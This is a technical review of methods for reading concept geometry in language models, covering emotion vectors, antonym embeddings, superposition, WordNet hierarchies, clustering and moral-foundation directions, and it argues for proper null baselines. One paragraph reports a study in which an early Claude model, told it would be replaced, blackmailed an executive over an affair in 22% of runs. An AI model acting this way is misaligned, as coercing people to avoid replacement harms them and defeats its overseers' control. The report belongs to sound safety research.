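Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested that expectation in another model, the open-weights Gemma 2 27B, which Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant. Hollowell used the same 171 words and procedure with a new set of Claude-written stories, then repeated the analysis without running the model, by averaging the fixed token embeddings of each story.

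| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma's token embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | 26% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Its correlation with valence | .81 | .72 | .48 |
| Variance on second component | 15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Its correlation with arousal | .66 | .67 | .18 |

The cosines among the 171 emotions were also similar with and without the layers. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of .99 at layer 31 and .96 in the token embeddings. Sofroniew and colleagues were therefore largely right about valence. Happy and sad stories use different words, and averaging the embeddings of those words is enough to produce much of the arrangement. As with the circle of months, the arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with joy and sadness as opposites.

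Arousal is the exception, since the layers seem to add most of it. Hollowell still does not count it as replicated, because arousal stopped matching the second component when the analysis used only the 45 rated emotions, and it was unstable in earlier layers.

### Opposition relative to a word list

Centring can produce a clearly negative cosine between joy and sadness even with 171 vectors, where it lowers the average cosine to only about −.006. That average includes many near-synonyms with cosines close to 1, and other pairs have to be negative to balance them. If the vectors formed ten tight groups of equal size, the average cosine between groups would be −1/9, or about −.11. If they formed just two, one pleasant and one unpleasant, every cosine between the groups would be −1. The cosine to expect from centring alone therefore depends more on the number of distinct groups than on the number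 of words.

The sign of a pair's cosine can also depend on which other emotions are on the list. If joy is at (10, 1) and sadness is at (10, −1), they are exact opposites after centring. Adding a third emotion, such as ecstasy at (10, 6), moves the average to (10, 2). The centred vectors become (0, −1) for joy, (0, −3) for sadness and (0, 4) for ecstasy. Joy and sadness now have a cosine of +1, even though their hidden states have not changed, because both are below the new average on the second coordinate.

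A negative cosine in a centred set means that two emotions differ from the list's average in opposite ways, which can be useful if the list is sensible. Hollowell found that 93 of the 171 emotions were on the negative half of Gemma's valence component. To see whether this surplus came from the model or the list, Hollowell used human ratings, available for 161 of the words, to predict how many of those would be on the negative side. The prediction was 101, and the actual number was 88. The surplus therefore comes from the list, and a list with more positive emotions would have a different zero point.

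Lists of tokens have the same problem. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the "sad" vector makes "excited" and "excitement" less likely as the next word, and that the "happy" vector does the same to "anger" and "angry". This is not fully independent evidence of opposition, because the "sad" vector is the average of the sad stories minus an average that includes the excited ones, and some of the effect follows from that subtraction.

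The angle between two feature directions depends on rescaling as well as centring, and whitening can leave the directions for joy and sadness nearly at right angles. A claim that a model represents two emotions as opposites therefore has to specify the list of emotions, the reference point and the scale.

### An opposite reference or a neutral one

Many studies compare only two kinds of text, contrasting a concept with either its opposite or its absence. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. In what they call a bipolar comparison, "This film is wonderful" is paired with "This film is awful". In a unipolar comparison, it is paired with "This film lasts two hours". Both comparisons give a direction that one might label "positive sentiment".

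They tested how well such directions carry over to new topics, using sentences about sentiment, political views and symptoms of depression. They computed the direction from some topics and the same difference for held-out topics, then measured the share of the new difference's squared length that lay along the original direction. This share is the squared cosine of the angle between the two, so 25% corresponds to a cosine of 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

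| Target | Against its opposite | Against a plain neutral sentence | Against an explicit denial or lack of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 24% | 53% | 88% |
| Left-leaning policy | 14% | 62% | 58% |
| Depression | 23% | 35% | 80% |

The contrast with the opposite carried over worst for all three. For the political direction, the figure was 14%, which corresponds to a cosine of only about .38. In Llama, then, the difference between left and right on health insurance is a poor guide to the difference on other policies. The pattern did not hold for sentiment in OLMo 3 7B, where all three figures were below 20% and the contrast with the opposite had the highest.

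Wording may explain some of the high figures. The explicit references include "I had no strong feelings about the film" and "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal". If many of these sentences contain a "no" or a "not" that the target sentences lack, the difference will partly be a direction for negation and will carry over to new topics for that reason. A plain neutral sentence avoids this but may differ from the target in other ways, such as by containing no opinion.

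Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tried to make positive sentences more positive and negative ones more negative. Adding a fixed direction can't do both, because it moves every hidden state the same way. They therefore used conceptors, which are filters that keep several directions to different degrees. Their method pushes each hidden state away from the midpoint of the two sets used to fit the filter, so hidden states on opposite sides move further apart. They then scored the changed hidden states with a probe.

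Filters fitted to a concept and its opposite strengthened both poles on average in all 30 conditions across five models. Filters fitted to a concept and a neutral reference did so in only seven, and on average they moved the opposite pole towards the target. If positive, neutral and negative texts lay along one line in that order, the neutral fit should have worked too, because the negative texts would be on the far side of the midpoint. Its failure suggests that the texts usually don't lie in that order along a line. Positive and negative texts may instead lie on the same side of neutral text because both express a feeling, which would be expected from the baseline of .5.

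The success of the bipolar fit is weaker evidence about the model, because the researchers specified which texts were opposites and the scores come from a probe trained to separate the same two poles. A simpler method, which pushed hidden states away from the midpoint along a single line, also strengthened both poles on average in every condition.

### Antonyms in word embeddings

Words with opposite meanings don't generally have opposite vectors. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, cites the linguist Lynne Murphy's definition of antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties but one. By this definition, "hot" and "cold" are very similar, since both are adjectives for temperature, so we should expect their vectors to have a high cosine similarity.

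Luisto compared the cosine similarities of antonym pairs and synonym pairs in five embeddings, including word2vec, GloVe and two recent ones from OpenAI. The two distributions were similar, but pairs made by shuffling the same words had a different distribution. Cosine similarity can therefore help distinguish related words from unrelated ones, but it is poor at distinguishing synonyms from antonyms.

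Luisto reports that the literature is thoroughly negative on whether the offsets between words contain a single direction for antonymy. In Luisto's tests, logistic regression, a linear classifier, scored about .5 at telling antonym pairs from synonym pairs when no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. A small neural network scored between .64 and .85, depending on the embedding, so the vectors contain relevant information.

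The low linear score may come from how the pairs are ordered. "Big" and "small" are opposites in either order, but the offset between them changes sign when we swap them. If a dataset lists its pairs in arbitrary order, the antonym offsets can't all point the same way along any one direction, even if every scale, such as size or temperature, has a perfectly straight axis. Looking for a single antonymy direction is therefore the wrong way to test whether models represent particular opposites along a line.

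Luisto's main observation is that UMAP, a method for flattening vectors into two dimensions, arranged the offsets in a swirl in which true pairs were mostly separate from shuffled ones. The swirl appeared across different embeddings and settings, but it vanished when UMAP compared the offsets by cosine instead of ordinary distance. Cosine ignores length, so the swirl may arise partly because words in true pairs are closer together than words in shuffled pairs. Luisto doesn't explain the shape, and it isn't evidence for an axis of opposition.

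### Opposite placement that saves space

Vectors can also be opposite for a reason unrelated to meaning or to the researcher's subtraction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes very small networks trained to compress a list of numbers and then recover it. Each number represents a feature of the input and is usually zero. The network compresses the list x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

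Suppose there are two features and h is a single number. One solution is W = [1, −1] with b = 0, so that h is the first feature minus the second. If the first feature is .8 and the second is zero, then h = .8. The network computes .8 for the first feature and −.8 for the second, which ReLU turns into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If only the second feature is active, h is negative, and ReLU sets the first feature to zero instead. The method fails only when both are active. With values of .8 and .5, for example, h is .3, and the network returns .3 and 0. This seldom happens when features are rarely active, so the network can store two features in one dimension with little error on average.

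Elhage and colleagues call such features an antipodal pair. The directions have a cosine of exactly −1, but the features are independent in the data and have no meanings that could be opposites. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, this arrangement persisted over a wide range of sparsity (how often a feature is zero). When some features never occurred together, the networks tended to place those opposite each other, because the arrangement fails when both features occur at once. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room, and otherwise close together.

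It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of the geometry is peculiar to their toy networks, and a large model has thousands of dimensions in which to keep features nearly at right angles. But the possibility complicates claims that a model represents two concepts as contraries. Joyful and sorrowful passages may rarely occur together, so a network might place the two emotions opposite each other to save space, as it might with Korean text and the Latin names of plants.

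Steering might not reveal the difference. In the example with two features, subtracting the first feature's direction makes h negative, and the network's output then indicates that the second feature is present. An experimenter would find that reducing one concept increased the other, just as with real opposites.

### Testing a claim of opposition

A better test compares joyful texts with one set of neutral texts and sad texts with another, matching each set for topic, length and style. Using different neutral texts removes the sampling error that a shared reference puts into both directions, but a real difference between emotional and neutral writing would still raise the cosine. For instance, if joy is at (12, 1), sadness is at (12, −1) and both neutral averages are at (10, 0), the directions are (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of .6. They have opposite signs in the second entry but are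 the same in the first. The whole directions are therefore not opposite, although the model may well represent valence along part of them.

The angle should also hold on topics that weren't used to compute the directions. A researcher could compute the joy direction from stories about work and the sadness direction from stories about family, then check whether the cosine is still negative. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion, which stops topics from creating differences between emotions but doesn't show that the opposition extends to other topics.

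They have some evidence that it extends to another kind of text. They computed two new sets of vectors from dialogues, one for the speaker's emotions and one for the other person's. The two vectors for each emotion were nearly at right angles, but the cosines among the 171 emotions formed a similar pattern in both sets. The model may therefore have more than one direction for sadness, each with its own counterpart for joy.

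The cosine needs a baseline from unrelated pairs that have gone through the same procedure. In a centred set, joy and sadness should be more opposed than joy and emotions from other distant groups, such as surprise or boredom. Some of the comparison pairs should be concepts that appear together as rarely as joy and sadness but aren't contraries, because a model may make such concepts antipodal just to save space. If these pairs are equally opposed, saving space is enough to explain the opposition between joy and sadness. Where the poles are single words, the pairs also need matching for frequency, because markedness can make one pole more common than the other.

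Finally, the two directions should have opposite effects on the model's output. Adding and subtracting just one of them isn't enough to show this. For small steps, the output changes roughly in proportion to the step, so reversing the step reverses the change for any direction, including a random one.

Khan and colleagues used random directions as a control for this reason. They built a valence direction from four positive emotions minus four negative ones, then added and subtracted it while a Qwen model judged the sentiment of tweets. They measured the effect as half the difference between the two results. At least one of 50 random directions had a larger effect than the raw valence direction. After they projected out components of neutral text, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, the valence direction had a larger effect than all 50. The evidence that it differs from a random direction depends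 on this projection.

Comparing two separately computed directions is more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's effect correlated at .85 with how well its activation had predicted the model's preferences beforehand. This is good evidence that the vectors affect choices in line with valence, but it doesn't show that "hostile" is the opposite of "blissful", since other unpleasant emotions also lowered the scores.

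Of the paper's experiments, one on blackmail comes closest to testing a pair of opposites. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model chose blackmail 22% of the time in this scenario. Across the blackmail tests, adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate of blackmail and subtracting it lowered the rate, while the "calm" vector had the reverse effects.

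The two vectors aren't independent, however, because both are differences from the same average. If their cosine were −.6, for example, each unit step towards "calm" would also move .6 units away from "desperate", and the result for "calm" might just repeat the result for "desperate". Steering with only the part of "calm" that is at right angles to "desperate" would test this. If blackmail still fell, calm would have an effect of its own. If it didn't, the two vectors would be acting along a single axis, as a claim of opposition requires.

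When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector at the greatest strength they tried, the model often told the entire company about the affair instead of using it for blackmail. This suggests that one axis does not fully explain the model's behavior.

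## Orthogonal hierarchies and the random-concept objection

Almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so claims based on right angles between feature directions need careful controls, as one dispute shows. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported that a language model uses right angles to encode the fact that mammals are a kind of animal. Critics then found the same right angles using lists of random words, and Park responded with new baselines.

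### The predicted right angle

The paper studies the model's unembedding vectors. The model is more likely to produce a token whose vector has a larger dot product with the last hidden state. Park and colleagues require that adding the "animal" vector to the hidden state make animal words more likely without changing the odds between, say, "dog" and "parrot". If the odds changed, the vector would also partly represent "mammal" or "bird". All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words must share a lower one, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

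If mammals lie exactly as far along the animal direction as other animals do, the step from "animal" to "mammal" doesn't move along that direction at all. The prediction is therefore

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0,

where each word stands for the concept's vector. The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" themselves should not be at right angles. Their cosine should be positive, since every mammal is an animal.

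The angle depends on the scale, which the model's output doesn't settle: multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and every hidden state by the transpose of its inverse changes the angles but none of the dot products. Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary freely, such as gender and language, to be at right angles. They approximate such a scale by whitening, as Park and colleagues had done in 2023 for word pairs:

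g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, E[γ] is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has four words at (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The spread of the first entry is four times that of the second, so whitening divides the first entry by four. The cosine between the very similar pair (4, 1) and (4, −1) falls from .88 to 0, and the cosine between the nearly opposite pair (4, 1) and (−4, 1) rises from −.88 to 0, so both pairs end up at right angles.

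The word lists came from WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words in a hierarchy. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 entries per vector. They computed each concept's vector as

ℓ = (u · m) u, with u = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖,

where m is the average of the whitened vectors of the concept's words, C is their covariance matrix and C⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. Multiplying by C⁺ turns the average away from directions in which the words differ among themselves. The factor u · m gives ℓ the length of the average word's projection onto u. This estimator favours a direction on which all animal words have the same position, which is also the condition that produces the right angle.

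The cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0 throughout the noun and verb hierarchies, and the results for nouns were similar in LLaMA-3-8B. The finding holds only for whitened vectors, because the cosines were no longer close to 0 when Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them.

### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on an online forum, applied the same code to two other sets of words. One set had emotions in groups such as joy, sadness and anger, and the other had five "nonsense" categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both sets gave much the same picture as the animals, and joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and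 colleagues developed the argument and showed that unembedding vectors from an untrained model also give this picture.

The weakest part of the objection is the critics' argument that joy and sadness are opposites, so their vectors should point in opposite directions, and that making them perpendicular prevents steering both ways. Park's vectors represent the presence or absence of a property, and the theory puts every word that lacks the property at zero. A joyful word lacks sadness just as "table" does, so it should also be at zero on the sadness vector. The difference between the two vectors represents the contrast between the emotions, and a researcher could steer along it in either direction. Negative cosines between emotions, like those in Claude, depend on a different reference point.

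The nonsense categories are a more serious problem because random lists produce the same pattern, so meaning can't explain it. Golechha and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of dimensions and to whitening.

The cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions typically has size 1/√n. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 entries, so the typical size is .022, and about 95% of random cosines lie within .044 of zero. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's n entries add up to 1, so they average 1/n, and a typical entry has size 1/√n.

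Whitening pushes the token vectors further apart. In a space with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all the vectors perpendicular, apart from a small effect of centring. Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but most pairs can still be nearly perpendicular.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are perpendicular. They declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". None of these words means anything. If each token has a 1 in its own entry and zeros elsewhere, and each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

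- blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0),
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0),
- lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0).

The dot product of blegg and lant − blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as it is for "animal" and "mammal minus animal". The difference between lant and nant is also perpendicular to blegg. Any other invented hierarchy over these tokens would give the same result, so the right angles are not evidence of how the model organises its concepts.

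### Park's baselines

Park replied on the forum with new baselines, which are also in the published version of the paper. The baselines vary whether the parent is the true one, whether each token keeps its own unembedding vector, and whether every estimate uses all the words.

| Vectors | Parent | Words used for each concept | Cosine of parent with child − parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | True | All | Near 0 |
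| Real | Random concept | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled among tokens | True | All | Near 0 |
| Real | True | A separate random 70% | Near 0 |
| Shuffled among tokens | True | A separate random 70% | About −.2 |

The random-parent baseline shows that the number of dimensions can't fully explain the result. The test measures the cosine between the parent vector and child − parent, so the parent vector appears on both sides, once with a minus sign. If all concept vectors were perpendicular to one another and equally long, this cosine would be −.71 instead of zero.

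However, this baseline doesn't separate real hierarchies from invented ones. In the six-token example, the wrong parent "rube" has a cosine of −.5 with lant − rube, while the right parent has a cosine of 0, so the nonsense hierarchy passes the test as well as the animal hierarchy does.

Shuffling gives each token another token's vector, which destroys the meaning of every category but leaves the word lists unchanged. Every mammal word is still on the list of animal words, and this inclusion is enough to produce the right angle. Suppose that all word vectors are perpendicular to each other and have squared length d, and that a parent has N words. The squared length of the parent's average is d/N. The dot product of the parent's average with the child's is also d/N, because each of the child's words occurs once in the parent's list. The parent's average is therefore perpendicular to the difference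 between the two averages. The critics' nonsense categories had the same inclusion, since the parent list was the union of the child lists.

Park and colleagues then weakened the inclusion by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. On average, the dot product between parent and child is still d/N, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(.7N), because averaging fewer words cancels less of what is peculiar to each. The dot product of the parent with child − parent is therefore negative. On these assumptions, the cosine would be about −.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −.16 for one with a quarter, so we would expect the reported value of about −.2 from unrelated vectors with partly overlapping lists. That value is also nine times the standard deviation for random directions, so its difference from the real vectors' near-zero cosine isn't just noise.

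The real vectors stay at a right angle because animal words have something in common. In the six-token example, if we compute "blegg" from b and c only and "lant" from a, the cosine between blegg and lant − blegg is −.58. If we then give a, b and c a seventh entry of 5 to represent a shared property, the cosine becomes −.08. The shared property makes up most of the parent's vector and cancels out of the difference between child and parent, so the angle depends little on which words went into each average.

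### What the baselines rescue

The comparison with shuffled vectors supports the claim that the words in a WordNet category share a component in Gemma's unembedding space, and that the category's subcategories have that component to about the same degree. The original plots seemed to support a broader claim.

Two other results support this better than the right angle does. Park and colleagues computed each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for words in the category and 0 for others. The projections were near 1 for held-out words and near 0 for random words. With shuffled vectors, they were near 0 for held-out words too, and a nonsense category of unrelated words should also fail this test. Sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors, which the theory predicts because both contain the "animal"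 component. Shuffling removed this similarity but not the similarity between parent and child concepts, which arises because a parent's set of words includes its children's.

These tests could be stricter. Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to the word lists, so a random split can put "dog" among the training words and "Dogs" among the held-out ones. Shuffling individual tokens separates these forms, so the shuffled baseline loses an easy source of similarity as well as the category. A better baseline would keep all forms of a word together when shuffling. The 70% samples also overlap heavily, since on average 70% of the words used for a child are also used for its parent. Estimates with no words in common would be more convincing.

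Some of the orthogonality also follows from arithmetic. If each of a parent's words belongs to exactly one child, the parent's average is the weighted average of its children's, so the dot products of the parent with child − parent average to zero under the same weights, whatever the vectors are. For two equally large children at (3, 1) and (1, −1), the parent is at (2, 0) and the cosines are .71 and −.71, which average to zero even though neither difference is close to orthogonal to the parent. The evidence therefore has to come from individual concepts, as Park and colleagues plot it, and not from a mean over all of them.

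They also calculated how adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to the hidden state changes the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. It raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, and a change of that size alters the odds between two words by a factor of more than three. The theory's requirement that these odds stay the same holds on average, but not for individual pairs of words. The calculation also isn't independent evidence, because the change in two words' relative logits is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between their word vectors, and the researchers had fitted the concept vectors to the same words.

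Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies without relying on right angles. Unlike Park's method, theirs covers middle layers and names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They learned linear maps from a child's hidden state to its parent's and tested them on branches held out of training. For example, they trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on places in Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors derived from the maps identified the right parent for 68% of places and 93% of organisations, compared with 41% and 35% for the average of the children's hidden states. Set inclusion is unlikely to explain success on new branches. The hierarchy may still come from text statistics, since Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges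 from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry from how often words appear together.

### Why simplices remain uninformative

Park and colleagues also claim that the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four. They reason that the model must be able to make fish words more likely without changing the odds between mammal and bird words. This requires a direction towards "fish" that is perpendicular to the line from "mammal" to "bird", and no such direction would exist if all three lay on one line.

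Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do either. The critics' nonsense categories formed simplices, and so did animal categories with untrained vectors. The prediction would come true whether or not the theory was right, so its success is almost no evidence for the theory.

Finding other concepts outside the simplex is no more informative. A simplex with k corners has only k − 1 dimensions, so with far fewer corners than the space has dimensions, it fills none of the space's volume, just as a triangle fills none of a room's. A random point has essentially no chance of landing in it. Golechha and colleagues add that even with more categories than dimensions, a random vector would be unlikely to fall inside unless the number of categories were astronomical.

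None of Park's baselines addresses this. The published plot shows animal words gathering around the right corners, but Park et al. computed those corners from the same words. Showing that held-out animal words gather there too would be more informative, because held-out words from a nonsense category should not gather around that category's corner.

### Random subspaces and the shape of the data

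Random directions can also mislead when the claim is that concepts overlap. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add and multiply two-digit numbers. They examined 108 concepts, such as the units digit of the answer or the amount carried, in the hidden state at the equals sign. For each concept, they grouped the problems by its value (0 to 9 for a digit), averaged the hidden states in each group, and found the directions that separated the averages. These directions span a subspace, which is a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. The median subspace had nine dimensions and the largest had 199.

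To compare two concepts, they measured the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. They did the same for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same numbers of dimensions. They counted two concepts as overlapping if their angle was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile of the random angles, with a correction for the number of comparisons. By this standard, 78 to 91% of concept pairs overlapped, depending on the model and task.

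Matching the number of dimensions matters because larger subspaces tend to be closer together by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the smallest angle between two random subspaces is typically about 85 degrees if each has nine dimensions, but about 64 degrees if each has 199. With a fixed cut-off of 80 degrees, almost any two of the larger subspaces would seem to overlap.

But the random subspaces are equally likely to point in any direction, whereas hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. If ten of the 4,096 dimensions held 90% of the variance in equal shares, two unrelated vectors drawn with that covariance would have a typical cosine of about .28, compared with .016 if the variance were spread evenly. Directions computed from real hidden states tend to point towards the dimensions with the most variance, so two concepts could look much closer than random subspaces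 for that reason alone. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their interventions, where the random subspaces match the number of dimensions but hold very little of the variance.

A better null model would have the same covariance as the data. One could build it by shuffling the concept's values among the problems, recomputing the group averages, and keeping as many directions as for the real concept. The resulting subspaces would tend to align with the same high-variance dimensions without encoding the concept. Kumar and colleagues already shuffle the values 1,000 times to decide how many directions to keep, so they could compute these angles with little extra work.

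Much of the reported overlap is probably real. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits, 21, determines both the last digit of the answer and the 2 that is carried, so the subspaces for these concepts should share directions. A null that matches the covariance could even hide some of this overlap. Only the operands change from one problem to the next, so the concepts themselves produce much of the variance that the null would copy. The overlap could therefore be real without exceeding such a null, although exceeding it would be strong evidence of shared structure.

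## Clusters, principal axes and circles

Clusters need a null model as much as overlapping subspaces do, because clustering methods find groups in any data. The most common method, k-means, starts with k centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns k groups even when the data contain no clusters.

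If points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with k = 2 cuts the line in the middle. Researchers often judge the result by its silhouette score, the average over all points of (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Tight, well-separated groups score close to 1. The two halves of the line get a fairly high score, about .63, although there are no clusters. In thousands of dimensions most distances are similar, so even real clusters can score far lower. No fixed threshold works for both cases, so the score has to be compared with that of data that has the same covariance but no other structure.

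Researchers can also repeat the clustering on a new sample, or compare the groups with labels they fixed in advance. A common measure is adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance.

Two-dimensional maps made with UMAP or a similar method, t-SNE, cannot preserve all the distances between high-dimensional vectors. In 2,000 dimensions, 2,001 points can be equally far from one another, but in a plane at most three can, so a map of ten equidistant vectors has to show some of them as closer than others. Both methods are designed to keep each point near its nearest neighbours. Random points have nearest neighbours too, so a map of noise can contain clumps.

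*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a forum post from Apollo Research, argues that maps of sparse-autoencoder features show that the locations of a model's features matter. If the locations held no further information, the post argues, the maps would be a random mess. But a map of noise can also look orderly, so the map's appearance is weak evidence. The fact that neighbouring features have related meanings is better evidence, and researchers can check this in the original space without drawing a map.

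Principal component analysis can produce a curve from a plain sequence. If each item resembles its neighbours and the resemblance fades with distance, the leading components are approximately waves. An item at position t, between 0 and 1, lies near cos(πt) on the first component and cos(2πt) on the second, up to scale. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, the items form a parabola. If the sequence closes on itself, the waves are a sine and a cosine, and the items form a circle. An arc in such a plot therefore shows that nearby items have similar vectors, but not that the model treats the sequence as curved.

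### Parallelograms and lobes

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure among the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the small model Gemma-2-2b. They computed the differences between pairs of feature directions and grouped these differences with k-means. If the same offset led from each country to its capital, the country–capital differences should have formed their own group, but the search found mostly noise.

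To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's hidden states for pairs of words with known relations, such as Austria and Vienna. In the earliest layer, the offsets between paired words varied most along a direction that mainly reflected word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", while "Austria" and "Vienna" are about equally long, so the two offsets pointed in different directions. They removed the influence of such irrelevant features with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions along which labelled groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. This made the parallelograms much clearer and the clusters of offsets for each relation tighter.

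Some of this improvement comes from the method, because linear discriminant analysis uses the relation labels to find directions that make the labelled groups tight. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, it can usually find such directions for randomly labelled groups too. Li and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled labels. A test on word pairs not used to fit the method would also help, as would removing only the word-length direction, since that requires no relation labels. Even then, the offsets of wrong pairs, such as France and Vienna, might fall into the same cluster as those of correct pairs.

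Li and colleagues then tested whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they computed the phi coefficient,

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁• m₀• m•₁ m•₀),

where m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both fired, m₀₀ the number in which neither did, m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one did, and the terms in the denominator are the totals for each feature firing or not firing. If two features each fire in 20 of 100 blocks and coincide in 10, φ is .375. If they coincided in only 4, as independent features would on average, φ would be 0.

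Li and colleagues clustered the features by φ, without using their directions, and called the groups "lobes". With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The lobes matched clusters based on cosine similarity 954 standard deviations better than they matched the same clusters with shuffled labels. A classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction 74 standard deviations better than from a random direction.

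These numbers leave no doubt that the directions are related to which features fire together, but they don't measure how strong the relation is. With 16,000 independent observations, even a correlation of .08 would be ten standard deviations from zero. Random directions are also a weak baseline, since they lack any structure that the autoencoder's directions might have for other reasons. For example, hidden states from code may share a common component. If the directions of many features that fire on code include some of that component, they will be similar even if the features have different meanings.

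Lobes are also weak evidence of how individual concepts are related. Firing in the same 256-token block is mostly evidence of a shared topic or genre. Features for semicolons and for the word "return" may fire in the same blocks because both occur in code. Features for "kids" and "juveniles" may fire in different blocks because "kids" is common in chat and "juveniles" in scientific papers. The brain analogy also doesn't imply that the model processes code in a separate part of the network, since all the directions belong to the same layer.

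Li and colleagues compared the overall shape of the cloud of features with a null, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance. They estimated the cloud's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, and subtracted it from the Gaussian's. A Gaussian has the highest entropy possible for its covariance, so any other distribution gives a positive difference. The measure is therefore sensitive to clusters, but it would also be positive for a smooth ring. Li and colleagues conclude that clustering is strongest in the middle layers, but they also describe the difference as smaller there, which by their definition would mean less clustering.

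### Six moral directions

A test with few concepts may be unable to detect a grouping. In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into six foundations: three that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and three that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether the open model OLMo-2 1B arranges the foundations in the same two groups. For each foundation, a linear probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones, and its weights served as the foundation's direction.

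Six directions have 15 pairwise cosines, six within the predicted groups and nine between them. At layer 7, the rounded cosines that Reblitz-Richardson reports average .265 within groups and .260 between them. The permutation test compares this gap with the gap for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten divisions, including the predicted one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, and no gap, however large, could be significant at the usual .05 level.

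Shuffling the 15 cosines freely would be the wrong way to get around this. It would allow p-values as low as .0002, since there are 5,005 ways to choose six cosines, but the cosines aren't independent because each direction contributes to five of them. Adding a seventh direction would help more, since there are 35 ways to divide seven directions into groups of three and four, and the smallest possible p-value would be .029.

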